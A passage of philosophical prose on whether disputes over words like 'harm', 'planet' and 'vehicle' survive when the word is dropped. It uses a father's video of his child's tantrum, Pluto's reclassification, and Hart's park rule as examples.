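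Only in the tantrum and nude rows can each side think the other mistaken even though no evidence would fully end the dispute. If the child's schoolmates later found the video and teased her, that would be evidence of harm. But if she never learns that thousands of strangers laughed at her, the father and the grandmother could agree on every detail and still disagree about whether he harmed her.

The answers depend on the particular dispute, though, so two disputes about the same word can have different answers. If Waismann's gigantic animal replaced the blurry one, evidence would no longer help and a stipulation would have almost no downside. If the grandmother claimed that the girl had stopped sleeping since the video went online, the answers in the row for harm would be more like those for the face match.

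People who know the same facts can also disagree about object categories, as they do about the tantrum and the nude. Some astronomers still say it was a mistake to exclude Pluto from the planets, and they know as much about Pluto as those who voted to exclude it. If both sides followed Chalmers's procedure and stopped using the word "planet", they would have little left to disagree about except which ways of grouping bodies are useful to astronomers. The father and the grandmother, by contrast, would still disagree about whether to take down the video if they stopped using the word "harm". But this can happen with object concepts too, since two residents in Hart's park could stop using the word "vehicle" and still argue about whether to let in a mobility scooter.
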